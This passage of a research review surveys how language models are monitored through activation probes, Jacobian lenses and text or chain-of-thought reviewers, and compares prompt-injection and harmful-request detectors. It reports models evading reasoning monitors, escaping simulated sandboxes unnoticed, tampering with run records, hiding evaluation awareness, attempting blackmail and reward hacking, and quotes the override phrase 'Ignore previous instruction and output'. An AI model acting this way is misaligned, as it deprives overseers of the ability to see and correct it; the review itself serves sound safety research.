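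Last-token reading also detected more in the chat models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 91% of harmful requests on average, against 81% for max-pooling of unformatted text. This advantage depended on the chat format, without which last-token reading caught only 69%. Sadeghi and Becker also found the last token better than max-pooling for truthfulness and sentiment, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

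### Self-harm and the choice of layer

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained a logistic probe on the last token at every layer of four chat models to find where in the network a signal appears. They used two datasets of 400 and 600 social media posts. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

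The best probe was always in the last or second-to-last layer, reported as 93% to 97% of the way through the network. The best AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.82 on the first dataset and from 0.92 to 0.97 on the second, so the choice of data mattered more than the choice of model. On the first dataset, the probes missed posts that used figurative language and falsely flagged posts about mental health advocacy.

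In the 28-layer Llama model, the mean difference separated the second dataset's classes best at layer 14, with a Cohen's d of 2.20, while the logistic probe kept improving until layer 27. In Gemma, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.97 on the same dataset, but Cohen's d along the mean difference was only 1.18, which would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores were normally distributed. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions, which a logistic probe can combine. Noisy coordinates, as in the two-dimensional example, could also explain the gap between the two methods.

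The late peak probably isn't a general rule. In three of Llorente-Saguer's four model families, the harm direction had an AUROC above 0.92 from early layers onward, while in Qwen2.5 it fell below 0.80 for most of the network and recovered near the end. Sadeghi and Becker found that, averaged over three concepts, a layer 44% of the way through the network had an AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's. The late peak for self-harm may also be partly due to the method, because Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros penalised large probe weights but didn't rescale the activations. Activations usually grow through the network, so the same penalty restricts a probe less in later layers.

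A direction from one layer also can't simply be used at another. The self-harm directions in neighbouring layers had average cosine similarities between 0.76 and 0.92, but the similarity between directions in the first and last thirds of the network was only 0.14 to 0.38.

The agreement across families in both studies is evidence of replication rather than transfer, because each model got its own direction, fitted with labels. The residual streams in Llorente-Saguer's four families have 896, 1,024, 2,048 and 1,152 numbers, so a direction from one family can't be applied to another without some way of matching their activations. Llorente-Saguer moved directions between versions of the same model, which worked well in three families and badly in Gemma-3. Replication is still useful to an operator here, because harm and self-harm are properties of the input, so the old labels stay valid for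 a new model.

### Putting the residual stream into words

Finding each of the directions described so far required labelled examples of its property. Lens methods avoid this by using the model's own vocabulary. The oldest, the logit lens, multiplies the stream at a middle layer by W_U, the matrix that normally converts the final stream into a score for each token, to produce a ranked list of tokens. This works reasonably well in late layers, but the list is often meaningless in early layers because they use different coordinates.

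Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for the change of coordinates in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a final coordinate. They compute

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

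over 1,000 ordinary text samples, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onward. To read an activation, they calculate

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Suppose the later layers simply swap two coordinates on average. An activation of (3, 0.5) then becomes (0.5, 3). If the output vector for "fake" is (0, 1) and the one for "car" is (1, 0), then before rescaling "fake" scores 3 and "car" 0.5. The logit lens would skip the swap and rank "car" first.

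The averaging matters because the effect in a single text would mix a general tendency to say a word with how that particular text uses it. The average keeps the general tendency, including the tendency to say the word later. Barez and colleagues contrast this with earlier lenses, which mainly estimate the next token.

For each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives one direction in the stream, a row of W_U Jₗ. Taking the dot product of this direction with the activation is the same calculation as scoring with a linear probe, but the weights come from the model and unlabelled text. An operator can therefore get a direction for "fraud" without any examples of fraud, though someone still has to choose the words and the threshold.

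Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on prompts that require the model to work out a concept found in neither the prompt nor the next token. It recovered these concepts more often than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt. It also beat the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction and so tends to show the answer too early. In one safety audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its reply without any warning. The lens's top words at those results included "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

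These directions also affect behaviour. In a test scenario where it could blackmail someone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never tried to in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fictional" and "benchmark", it tried in 13.

The lens covers only concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of the lists it produces make no sense. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they just show the next token. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend using the lens only alongside other monitoring.

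*U-Space* (2026) notes that the matrix is specific to one checkpoint, so the operator has to recompute it after a model update. This takes only unlabelled text, and in Gurnee and colleagues' tests as few as 10 samples were enough to beat the other lenses. *J-Comm* (2026) points out that the same token names the direction in every model, even though the vector differs. A rule such as "raise an alarm if 'fraud' is among the top 25 words" can therefore be reused on a new model without new labels, but its hit rate and false-alarm rate could change.

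More expressive methods produce sentences instead of word lists. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about an activation inserted into it. It needs training, but not separate labels for each new question. Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods require more resources and can give plausible descriptions with no basis in the activation.

In an independent test, all these methods were unreliable at one difficult task, detecting when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it recognises a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its written reasoning. They tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens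 reading, and activation oracles. None consistently beat chance, even though the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. However, they built every method on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned one, so part of the failure may come from the fine-tuning.

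## Outputs and written reasoning

An operator can attach an existing text monitor to a new model without refitting it or matching the two models' activations, because a command that an agent runs is the same string whichever model wrote it. This avoids the problem of moving a direction from one model's activations to another's. The monitor won't work equally well on every model, though, because models differ in how much of what they are doing shows up in the text.

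### Classifiers and model reviewers

The simplest text monitor is a classifier, a model that developers train on labelled texts to score new ones. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which caught more harmful requests than Llorente-Saguer's probe, work this way. If a classifier reads only the user's request, replacing the chat model can't change the classifier's scores. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same as long as users keep sending the same sorts of requests. But it can detect only properties of the request. If a classifier reads replies, its rates may change with the chat model, because a new model may phrase harmless answers differently and some of those phrasings may score above the old threshold.

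Agents leave a longer and more varied record, so reviewing it often requires a more flexible method. Commonly, a language model reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers), or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government research body). The operator explains in ordinary words what to flag, and the reviewing model returns a score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists this kind of reviewer as the layer after activation probes in the company's internal monitoring.

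How well monitoring works depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) therefore treats monitorability as a property of the AI system. It is the degree to which people can tell from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured this by giving agents a software task and, in some runs, a hidden side task (METR, 2026). The monitor read the transcript and the main task but not the instructions for the side task, and gave each run a score between 0 and 1. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the runs without a side task. The six main tasks in this early version ranged from 2 minutes to 4 hours of estimated work. Repeating the test with the same monitor and a different agent would show how much the catch rate depends on the agent.

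A stronger reviewer doesn't necessarily make up for the absence of an agent's written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a test of how well two OpenAI models spotted sabotage in agents' records at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. GPT-5.5 caught 56% of cases from the actions alone, and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra caught 54%. When the records included the agents' reasoning, both caught 99%. Both models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, so a reviewer with time to think might catch more from the actions. Still, the near-identical results suggest that the main limit was how much the actions revealed.

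### Why a model might have to write its plans down

The best-known case for monitoring reasoning comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies, research groups and universities. Its central argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The most severe harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, require long and difficult reasoning.
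2. A transformer can't do long and difficult reasoning without writing some of it down.
3. People and monitors can understand what it writes.
4. So a monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch such plans.

A transformer has to write things down because of its design. While the network processes a text, information moves between positions and up through the layers, but never back down. In a model with 60 layers, no chain of dependent steps can pass through more than 60 of them, however long the text is. Writing removes this limit by using the text as working memory. The model chooses a token using the top layer, then reads that token at the bottom layer, and the calculation can continue through another 60 layers. After 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain passes through about 60,000 layers.

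Korbak and colleagues add that models often write down reasoning they could have done internally. They call this the propensity to think out loud, as opposed to the necessity. This propensity makes monitors useful on easier tasks too, though Korbak and colleagues don't consider it robust.

They also argue that the reasoning is likely to be more candid than the reply. Developers reward replies for looking helpful and harmless, but the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models mostly rewards the final result, and the reasoning only has to help reach it. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would discourage in a reply. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and models that obeyed an injected instruction have named the website it came from.

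### Objections to the argument

Korbak and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. They leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. As companies trust agents with more important work, a short, simple action can do more damage. For example, an agent with write access to a hospital's records could ruin them without a long plan.

The limit on unwritten reasoning also depends on the architecture. Researchers have built models that pass their internal state back to the bottom of the network as a vector instead of as words. Such a model could reason at length without writing anything. The experts AISI interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) disagreed about whether these designs will replace current ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies have outside evaluators verify the "opaque serial depth" of all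 their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that bypasses readable text, which is about 60 layers in the example above.

Models learn from human text to use words in their ordinary meanings, but nothing in the architecture forces them to. Korbak and colleagues worry that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this habit, since it rewards results whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. Training the reasoning to look good could be worse, because the model might learn to leave out the parts a monitor needs. Even training only the replies may affect the reasoning somewhat, because the same weights usually produce both. But supervising the reasoning might also make models behave better, and the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry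 body, acknowledges that this could be worth some loss of monitorability.

Perhaps the weakest step is the inference from "some reasoning appears in the text" to "the incriminating reasoning appears in the text". An agent may need pages of notes to write a complicated program but only a moment's thought to decide to put a flaw in it. Its notes could then be long and necessary without mentioning the flaw. Whether the incriminating reasoning has to appear in the text depends on whether it is too hard for the model to do without writing.

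### How much models can do without writing

In its tests of models before release, AISI has measured how well they solve mathematics problems without written working. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main numbers from the December report by Taylor and colleagues. The researchers expressed each problem's difficulty as the time that a strong competition student would need to solve it. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems of about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems of about 40 minutes.

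These minutes describe the problems, not how long the model took. The problems are also all from mathematics, where models are unusually strong, so the figure for planning an unauthorised action could be quite different.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a separate estimate that covers more kinds of tasks. It uses 37 benchmarks, including science questions, puzzles, programming and strategy, to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. In earlier work on the same tasks, the researchers' median forecast was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

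Their estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate its limit. A curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. A commenter on the post questioned this assumption. It seems reasonable to expect Astra to fail at tasks lasting days, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and with only one the estimate would be over an hour.

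In the same fit, Astra's success rate is 80% at a length of only a minute and a half. The 80% length is relevant to misconduct because a model that wants to avoid being caught needs to succeed more than half the time. Astra also solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of another type of number puzzle, so its unwritten reasoning is still very uneven.

Longer text doesn't necessarily give a monitor more information, either. When the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, but a monitor reading those tokens would see only counting. The extra tokens can't lengthen a chain of steps beyond the number of layers, but they give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel.

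This shows that the set of tasks for which a model must write out its reasoning can shrink considerably from one model to the next, though it doesn't show that Astra conceals plans. A monitor that relies on the model needing to write would then cover fewer tasks.

### How far models control what they write

A model could also defeat a monitor by leaving the revealing parts out of its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this ability was low across frontier reasoning models. That finding was soon outdated, as recent models in AISI's tests were better than earlier ones at omitting particular content from their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to keep leaving it out when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网科技 reports.

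OpenAI saw a similar change in GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. At most output lengths, even a monitor with access to the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that Astra-class models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It has found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

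These tests mostly measure what a model can do when told to, and AISI gives no figure for how often models do it unprompted. A model that is harder to monitor also doesn't necessarily behave worse. In its alignment evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is harder to monitor. Some misconduct also remains easy to read in a model's reasoning, as when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own run records, according to 凤凰网科技.

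### What a monitor of actions alone misses

An operator who no longer trusts the reasoning could ignore it and check only what the agent does. AISI tested this option too. It asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can access, while a monitor checked their actions but didn't read their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protection, 凤凰网科技 reports these results:

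| Model | Share of attempts that got out without an alarm |
|---|---|
| Models tested earlier | Under 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release, safeguards off) | 45% |
| A model code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI hasn't disclosed | 32% |

The shares leave out the runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs and got out unnoticed in 45% of the other 36%, which is about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more relevant than the 16% figure if an attacker finds a way round the refusals, or if a later model stops refusing.

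Both figures give the share of all attempts in which the model gets out and the monitor raises no alarm, so they depend on the model's skill at getting out as well as the monitor's miss rate. A model that is bad at getting out scores low even if the monitor never raises an alarm. If a weak model gets out in 20 of 100 attempts and the monitor misses half of those, the share is 10%. If a stronger model gets out in 90 and the monitor again misses half, the share is 45%, although the monitor's miss rate hasn't changed. Part of the rise in AISI's results may therefore come from greater skill at getting out rather than better evasion, though the outcome is equally bad for an operator.

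The monitor caught nearly all the cases in which escape required the most complex actions. AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the downward trend will reverse by itself.

The experts in AISI's earlier interviews disagreed about whether monitoring actions will be enough to prevent harm when combined with control measures, such as blocking a suspicious action, undoing it, or having the model produce another one. These measures can make a mediocre monitor more useful, because a false alarm does little harm if the agent can try again. But they depend on the monitor detecting something suspicious, which it may not do if a harmful action looks innocent.

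### How training changes monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that monitorability depends on choices developers make at several stages of training, so an operator may not be able to rely on a single measurement for all language models. As proxies for monitorability, the study tracks how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it controls what its chain of thought contains.

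Pretraining affects the first proxy, since models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Pretraining normally aims to lower perplexity, so on this evidence developers can hardly improve a base model without also improving its unwritten reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved unwritten reasoning.

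Later training affects the second proxy, because reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, so this effect may be hard to avoid too.

OpenAI warns that these are "imperfect proxies for monitorability". A model may be able to reason without writing and still write everything down, as Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessity and propensity implies. It may also control its text very well but have no tendency to hide anything. An operator therefore can't work out from these proxies how many violations a particular monitor will catch. OpenAI still thinks that the two proxies together indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's results fit that prediction, but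 the agreement is less independent than it looks because both organisations rely on much the same two abilities.

### Attaching an old monitor to a new model

The text format, the reviewer's instructions and the definition of a violation carry over to a new model. The two error rates carry over only if the monitor reads nothing the model wrote.

| What the monitor reads | What stays valid for the new model | What the operator has to measure again |
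|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The scores, the threshold and both error rates | Nothing, unless users change what they send |
| Replies and actions | The instructions and the definition of a violation | Both error rates, on the new model's own records |
| Written reasoning | The same | Both error rates, and how much the model can do without writing or leave out on purpose |

A text monitor transfers, in the sense used for probes, if it runs on the new model and may well work there without new labels. But checking that it works is harder than for a probe that detects harmful requests, because old transcripts of misconduct show only how well the monitor works on the old model, while the probe's old labelled examples are still useful.

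The false-alarm rate is fairly easy to check, at least for a 5% limit, because Gao's minimum is only 59 harmless cases. Measuring the hit rate is harder because the new model has to misbehave, and a well-trained model often refuses. If it refused as often as Mythos 5.2, an operator would need about 280 runs to collect 100 attempts at misbehavior.

The attempts may also be unrepresentative. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. An operator who tests a reasoning monitor on agents that don't know about it could therefore overestimate how much text the monitor will have available to read once the agents do know.

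## Levels compared on the same inputs

Most of the scores reported so far can't show which level is best, because the studies used different prompts, models and labels. A fairer comparison uses the same inputs to test monitors that read different levels. In 2026, researchers made such comparisons for prompt injections, harmful requests, conversations about weapons, and sycophancy. Their results suggest two monitors can track different properties of the same prompt, so the best monitor for one purpose may be a poor choice for another.

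### Five ways to detect a prompt injection

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detection methods on two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Each model received 2,000 attack prompts, which contained a task, such as summarising a support ticket, followed by outside text in which an attacker had hidden an instruction. They also used 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout. A language model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply did what the attacker wanted. Of the attacks, 800 succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

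One of the five methods is Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues developed in 2025. It measures what share of a selected head's attention at the last token of the prompt goes to the trusted task rather than the outside text. This share, called the head's focus, is essentially the ratio ρ that Qin and colleagues later used.

To choose the heads, Gupta and Tembey compared 30 normal sentences with 30 artificial injections of the form "Ignore previous instruction and output", followed by a word. They kept a head if

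mean focus (normal) − mean focus (injected) − 4 × (sum of the two standard deviations) > 0

Suppose a head's focus averages 0.8 on normal sentences and 0.3 on injected ones, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.06. Subtracting four times the sum of the standard deviations from the difference in averages gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the head is kept. If both standard deviations were 0.1, the result would be −0.3 and the head would be dropped. The alarm score is 1 minus the average focus of the remaining heads.

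This rule selected 19 heads in Qwen and 12 in Gemma. Gupta and Tembey ran the search separately in each model, so their result is a replication, as are the results for the other head-based monitors.

The table gives each method's AUROC for separating successful and unsuccessful attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method | What it reads | What its labels describe | Qwen: successful / unsuccessful | Gemma: successful / unsuccessful |
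|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention of selected heads at the last token | Whether an injection is present (used only to choose heads) | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Residual stream just before the reply | Whether an agent's latest tool result contains an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Rescaled residual stream in the outside text | Whether text comes from the system, user, assistant or a tool | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
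| J-Lens | Words from the Jacobian lens, such as "fraud" | Whether an injection is present | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
| PIShield | Residual stream at the last prompt token | Whether an injection is present | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was best at detecting successful attacks on both models, while PIShield was best at detecting unsuccessful ones. A single AUROC for all attacks would not have shown this difference. On Gemma, PIShield scored 0.935 overall and Attention Tracker only 0.707, largely because 72% of the attacks failed. An operator who mainly wants to stop successful attacks would still do better with Attention Tracker.

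Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for a model to recognise and therefore to reject, so a probe for the presence of an injection gives it a high score even though the injection fails. To obey an injection, the model has to bring information from the outside text into its reply, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that. However, a model that recognises an injection doesn't always resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 steps in which a probe correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

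The successful attacks may also differ from the others in wording, length or type. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that succeeded after adding a directive to treat the hidden instruction as authoritative. That directive could itself attract attention, but the replacements are probably not the main explanation for Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks. They make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma and only 7% of those on Qwen, yet the advantage was about the same on both models (0.25 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen).

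None of these scores shows how the methods perform at a low false-alarm rate, because Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds. J-Lens also uses the first 20 tokens of the reply, so this version couldn't block a reply before it starts.

### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

A monitor for harmful requests can be ambiguous in a similar way. It may give a high score because the request looks harmful or because the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, call these the judgment and the plan, and write the score as

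score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

If b is large, the monitor is a poor check on the model, even if it detects harm well. A persuasive framing that stops the model from refusing will also lower the monitor's score. The monitor can also flag harmless requests that the model refuses. Qwen3-8B at first declined to "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination". A monitor that read the last token before the reply flagged the request, while one that read the last token of the request itself did not.

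A and b are hard to measure because models mostly refuse the requests that are harmful. Mishra and colleagues therefore look at requests on which two models disagree. For models A and B, they take the requests that exactly one of them refused and compute

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

where π_A is the AUROC with which A's monitor ranks the requests A refused above those it answered, and π_B is the same for B. They call Π the disagreement statistic. Here is a small example with four requests:

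| Request | Refused by | Score if both monitors agree | Score if B's monitor follows B's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose both monitors give the scores in the third column. A's monitor ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so π_A is 0.75. B's monitor ranks the pairs the same way, but B refused the opposite requests, so π_B is 0.25 and Π is 0. If B's monitor instead gives the scores in the last column, it ranks all four pairs correctly, so π_B rises to 1 and Π to 0.75. Π is therefore 0 when the monitors rank the requests the same way, and it rises as each monitor's scores better match its own model's refusals.

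A score's Π could reach 1 only if the score matched the refusals perfectly. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues used the probability that a reply begins with a typical refusal opening, such as "Sorry". This probability measures the plan fairly directly, and its Π was 0.45 to 0.49, depending on the test set.

Mishra and colleagues applied the statistic, Π, to Latent Guard, a monitor by Zhao and colleagues. At each layer, Latent Guard measures the activation's cosine similarity to the average harmful and the average harmless training example, then averages the difference between the two similarities over all layers. Mishra and colleagues fitted it on 200 requests for each of 15 models from four developers. On a set of 1,048 new requests, Π was 0.04 when Latent Guard used activations at the last token of the request and 0.23 when it used those at the last token before the reply. Only fixed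 formatting tokens lie between these positions, so the model gets no new information about the request and only processes further what it has already read.

The plan also appears partway through the network. At the last token before the reply, the first 40% of layers were about as weakly connected to the refusal as the end of the request was. The connection grew from the middle layers onward and was strongest near the final layer.

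This supports the suggestion that Llorente-Saguer's last-token direction partly reflects the upcoming refusal. But Mishra and colleagues didn't test max-pooled activations, so they can't show what the max-pooled direction measures.

A low Π doesn't prove that a monitor doesn't depend on the plan, because the monitor could depend on a part of the plan that all the models share. But every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 requests, so their plans were far from identical.

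### The model's own refusal as a benchmark

A model that refuses harmful requests is already a detector, with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. To be useful as an extra check, a monitor should catch more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then compared how many harmful prompts each monitor caught.

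They ran this test on 2,248 requests that other researchers or models had reworded to hide harmful intent or make harmless requests look suspicious. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless ones and 32.1% of the harmful ones. These are medians over the 15 models:

| Monitor | Training examples | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | None | – | 32.1% |
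| Latent Guard, end of request | 200 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 200 | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 4,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 4,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 4,000 | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | None from this study | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The word-count baseline classifies requests by counting words and pairs of words, giving more weight to rare ones. It doesn't use the monitored model, yet it ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard applied at the end of the request in every model. A linear probe at that position did better than word counts, but only about as well as a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes from the text. So the activations there added little to what a text classifier could learn from the same examples. The main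 exception was persuasive framing, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a similar classifier on embeddings. The probe needed 2,000 examples of each class to get this advantage.

Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught a median of 43.9% of harmful prompts across models, compared with 32.1% for the models' refusals. The gap between these medians overstates the improvement in a typical model, because the two medians can come from different models. The median gain within a model was 7.4 percentage points.

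Part of even that gain comes from how Mishra and colleagues identified refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases, so a refusal phrased differently counted as an answer. In a sample of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others gave partial or sanitised help, or refused in unusual words. Latent Guard therefore got credit for catching many prompts that the model had already handled fairly safely. It also caught some real failures. Mishra and colleagues read the openings of 12 replies to flagged prompts, and three or four complied outright.

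The comparison covered 38 activation-based monitors, which combined different methods, training sets and token positions. Every monitor with a Π of at least 0.25 beat the model's refusal, by 4 to 10 points. Monitors with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over the refusal, and none beat it in clearly more models than it lost. In these tests, the monitors that caught more harm than the model's refusal did so mainly by reading the model's plan in finer detail than the final yes-or-no decision provides.

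Llama Guard 3 did better than the refusal even though it receives only the request, not the monitored model's plan. Jev, a commercial classifier that Mishra and colleagues used as an upper reference, caught 66.8%. Its developer hasn't published its size or training data, and each check needs a separate call to its service. Still, an operator who wants an independent check may do better with another text classifier than with one of these probes.

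The choice of harmless examples used to set thresholds can change how the monitors rank. When Mishra and colleagues set the thresholds only on harmless requests with alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the request caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model's refusals did. But at that threshold the probe flagged 59% of harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the typical model refused only 4% of them.

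### Labels and token position

The level of description may not be what caused these differences, because the monitors also had different training labels and read different tokens. Some of the comparisons help separate these influences:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' two probes | Attention ratios at the last prompt token | Labels for presence or for obedience | AUROC for predicting obedience rises from 0.707 to 0.953 |
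| PIShield and the exposure probe | Residual stream near the end of the prompt, with labels for presence | Training prompts and layer | PIShield favours failed attacks, the exposure probe successful ones |
| Latent Guard on reworded requests | Method and the 200 training requests | Token position | Π rises from 0.05 to 0.42 just before the reply |
| Linear probe just before the reply | Method and token position | From 100 to 2,000 examples of each class, labelled for harm | Π falls from 0.25 to 0.12 |

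Qin and colleagues' result shows that labels can matter even when the heads, their measurements and the token are the same. So it would be wrong to say that attention heads in general track obedience and the residual stream tracks presence. PIShield and the exposure probe are even clearer evidence, because they favoured different attacks although both read the residual stream and learned from labels for the presence of an injection. That difference could come from their training prompts or their layers.

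However, labels can't help a monitor extract information that isn't available at a token. Mishra and colleagues built four monitors specifically to find a refusal direction. These had a Π of only 0.13 to 0.15 at the end of the request, against 0.44 to 0.48 just before the reply. This suggests that the level and the token position limit what a monitor can detect, while its training determines which of the available signals it uses.

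A test of the level itself should therefore keep the labels and tokens fixed.

### Attention and MLP outputs against the residual stream

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect conversations about biological and chemical weapons in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the method and labels the same but varied whether the probe read the residual stream, the outputs of the attention blocks or the outputs of the MLP blocks, using all layers together in each case. A block's output combines the contributions of all its heads or neurons, so this isn't a test of single heads or neurons.

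The comparison used a log-space AUROC, which averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A monitor that catches 40% of harmful conversations at every false-alarm rate in the lower range and 80% in the higher range has a log-space AUROC of 60%. An ordinary average would be 76%, because the higher range is ten times as wide. The log-space measure is therefore more relevant to an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

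| Model | Biology: best source and lead over the residual stream | Chemistry: best source and lead over the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention, 1.5 points | MLP, 12 points |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, 3.6 points | MLP, 6.6 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attention, 2.4 points | MLP, 10.9 points |

The chemistry results are convincing because the margins are large. Across repeated runs on the chemistry tests, the chosen method's standard deviation was 0.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The biology leads are less secure, and Llama's 1.5-point lead could easily be noise. The best source also changed with the topic and the model, so an operator can't choose it in advance with much confidence. He et al. chose between attention and MLP outputs based on their performance, which may make the selected probes look slightly better than they would on new data.

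One component's output may be more useful to a probe than the residual stream because the stream contains only the sum of what the blocks have added. A probe that reads the stream before and after a layer can subtract one from the other to recover the attention output plus the MLP output, but it can't separate the two. Suppose one coordinate of the MLP output is 1 for harmful conversations and 0 for harmless ones, while attention adds an unrelated random number between −3 and 3 to that coordinate. The MLP output separates the classes perfectly, but the sum barely does. This is only one possible explanation, since a probe might find a cleaner signal in other coordinates.

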